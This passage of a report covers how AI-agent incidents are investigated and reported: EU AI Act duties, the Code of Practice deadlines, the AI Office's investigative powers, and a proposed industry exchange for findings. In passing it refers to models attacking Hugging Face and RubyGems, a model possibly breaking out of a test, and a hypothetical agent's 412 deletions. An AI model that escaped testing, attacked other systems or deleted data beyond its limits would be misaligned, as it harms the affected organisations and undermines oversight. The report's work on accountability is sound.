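These are better reasons to restrict what investigators publish than what they may examine. OpenAI has already let outsiders read reasoning that it wouldn't let them publish. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers offer investigators on-site access to the model, or a special interface with technical support. They also want some information from confidential inquiries made public, for instance through partial data releases or regular trend reports. A quick inquiry could come first and a broader one later, as long as the company preserves the model and the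 logs in the meantime.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act already obliges some developers to report on causes. The duty applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models. Under Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has had the power to enforce this since 2 August 2026.

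The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily, sets out one way to comply. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a first report within two days of the developer learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The first report covers the chain of events, the model, the harm and the response, but not yet the root cause.

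The root-cause analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. An investigator could use this to compare what the model received with what it did. But the developer doesn't have to decide between misbehaviour and a flawed configuration, and the requirement doesn't mention the operator's permissions or intentions. The developer reports only to the best of its knowledge and must record what it doesn't yet know, which may include much of the operator's part in the incident.

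The final report, with the root-cause analysis, is due 60 days after the incident is resolved. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures. If a dispute over the cause delays the repair, it therefore delays this deadline too, although the developer must send an update at least every four weeks and add information as it becomes available. The Code also requires developers to keep the documentation for at least five years and specifies that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

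The AI Office can also demand evidence. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 allows the Commission to require documents from developers, with possible fines for misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. That could give it the chance to test the model, which METR and Redwood lacked. The AI Office issued its first formal requests on 29 August.

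The reach of these powers is uncertain. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that lawyers dispute how far the Act extends. According to Hardwareluxx, the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model broke out of a test and affected the EU market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so that model would be a difficult case for Article 92.

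Developers also have to judge which incidents are serious enough to report. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the German wiki incident, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law isn't entirely clear on how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

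An operator that builds its agent on another company's model can also complain to the Commission under Article 89(2) if it suspects that the model's developer has broken its obligations, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The complaint could prompt the Commission to ask for evidence, but it doesn't entitle the operator to see the developer's logs. A developer's employees and contractors can also report concerns to the AI Office anonymously.

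### A proposed industry exchange

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a draft proposal by the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Members of its Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would preserve prompts, traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials as evidence. They would send a confidential report within four business days, publish the preliminary facts within 30 days when appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days.

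Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a company would have to report even if its agent believed it was in a simulation. This rule is sensible because a company can report before anyone has settled the cause, and has less reason to choose a diagnosis in order to avoid reporting.

Justin Boitano, a vice-president at Nvidia, compared the harness to a flight recorder that experts could examine after an accident. But an air-accident investigator can take the recorder, while under SAFE the companies would preserve the evidence themselves. A harness may also miss the developer's hidden instructions and full reasoning. SAFE offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details, and membership would be voluntary.

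The draft focuses on agents that enter other organisations' systems or expose confidential information. The hypothetical company's 412 deletions would probably fall outside the exchange because they were all from its own database.
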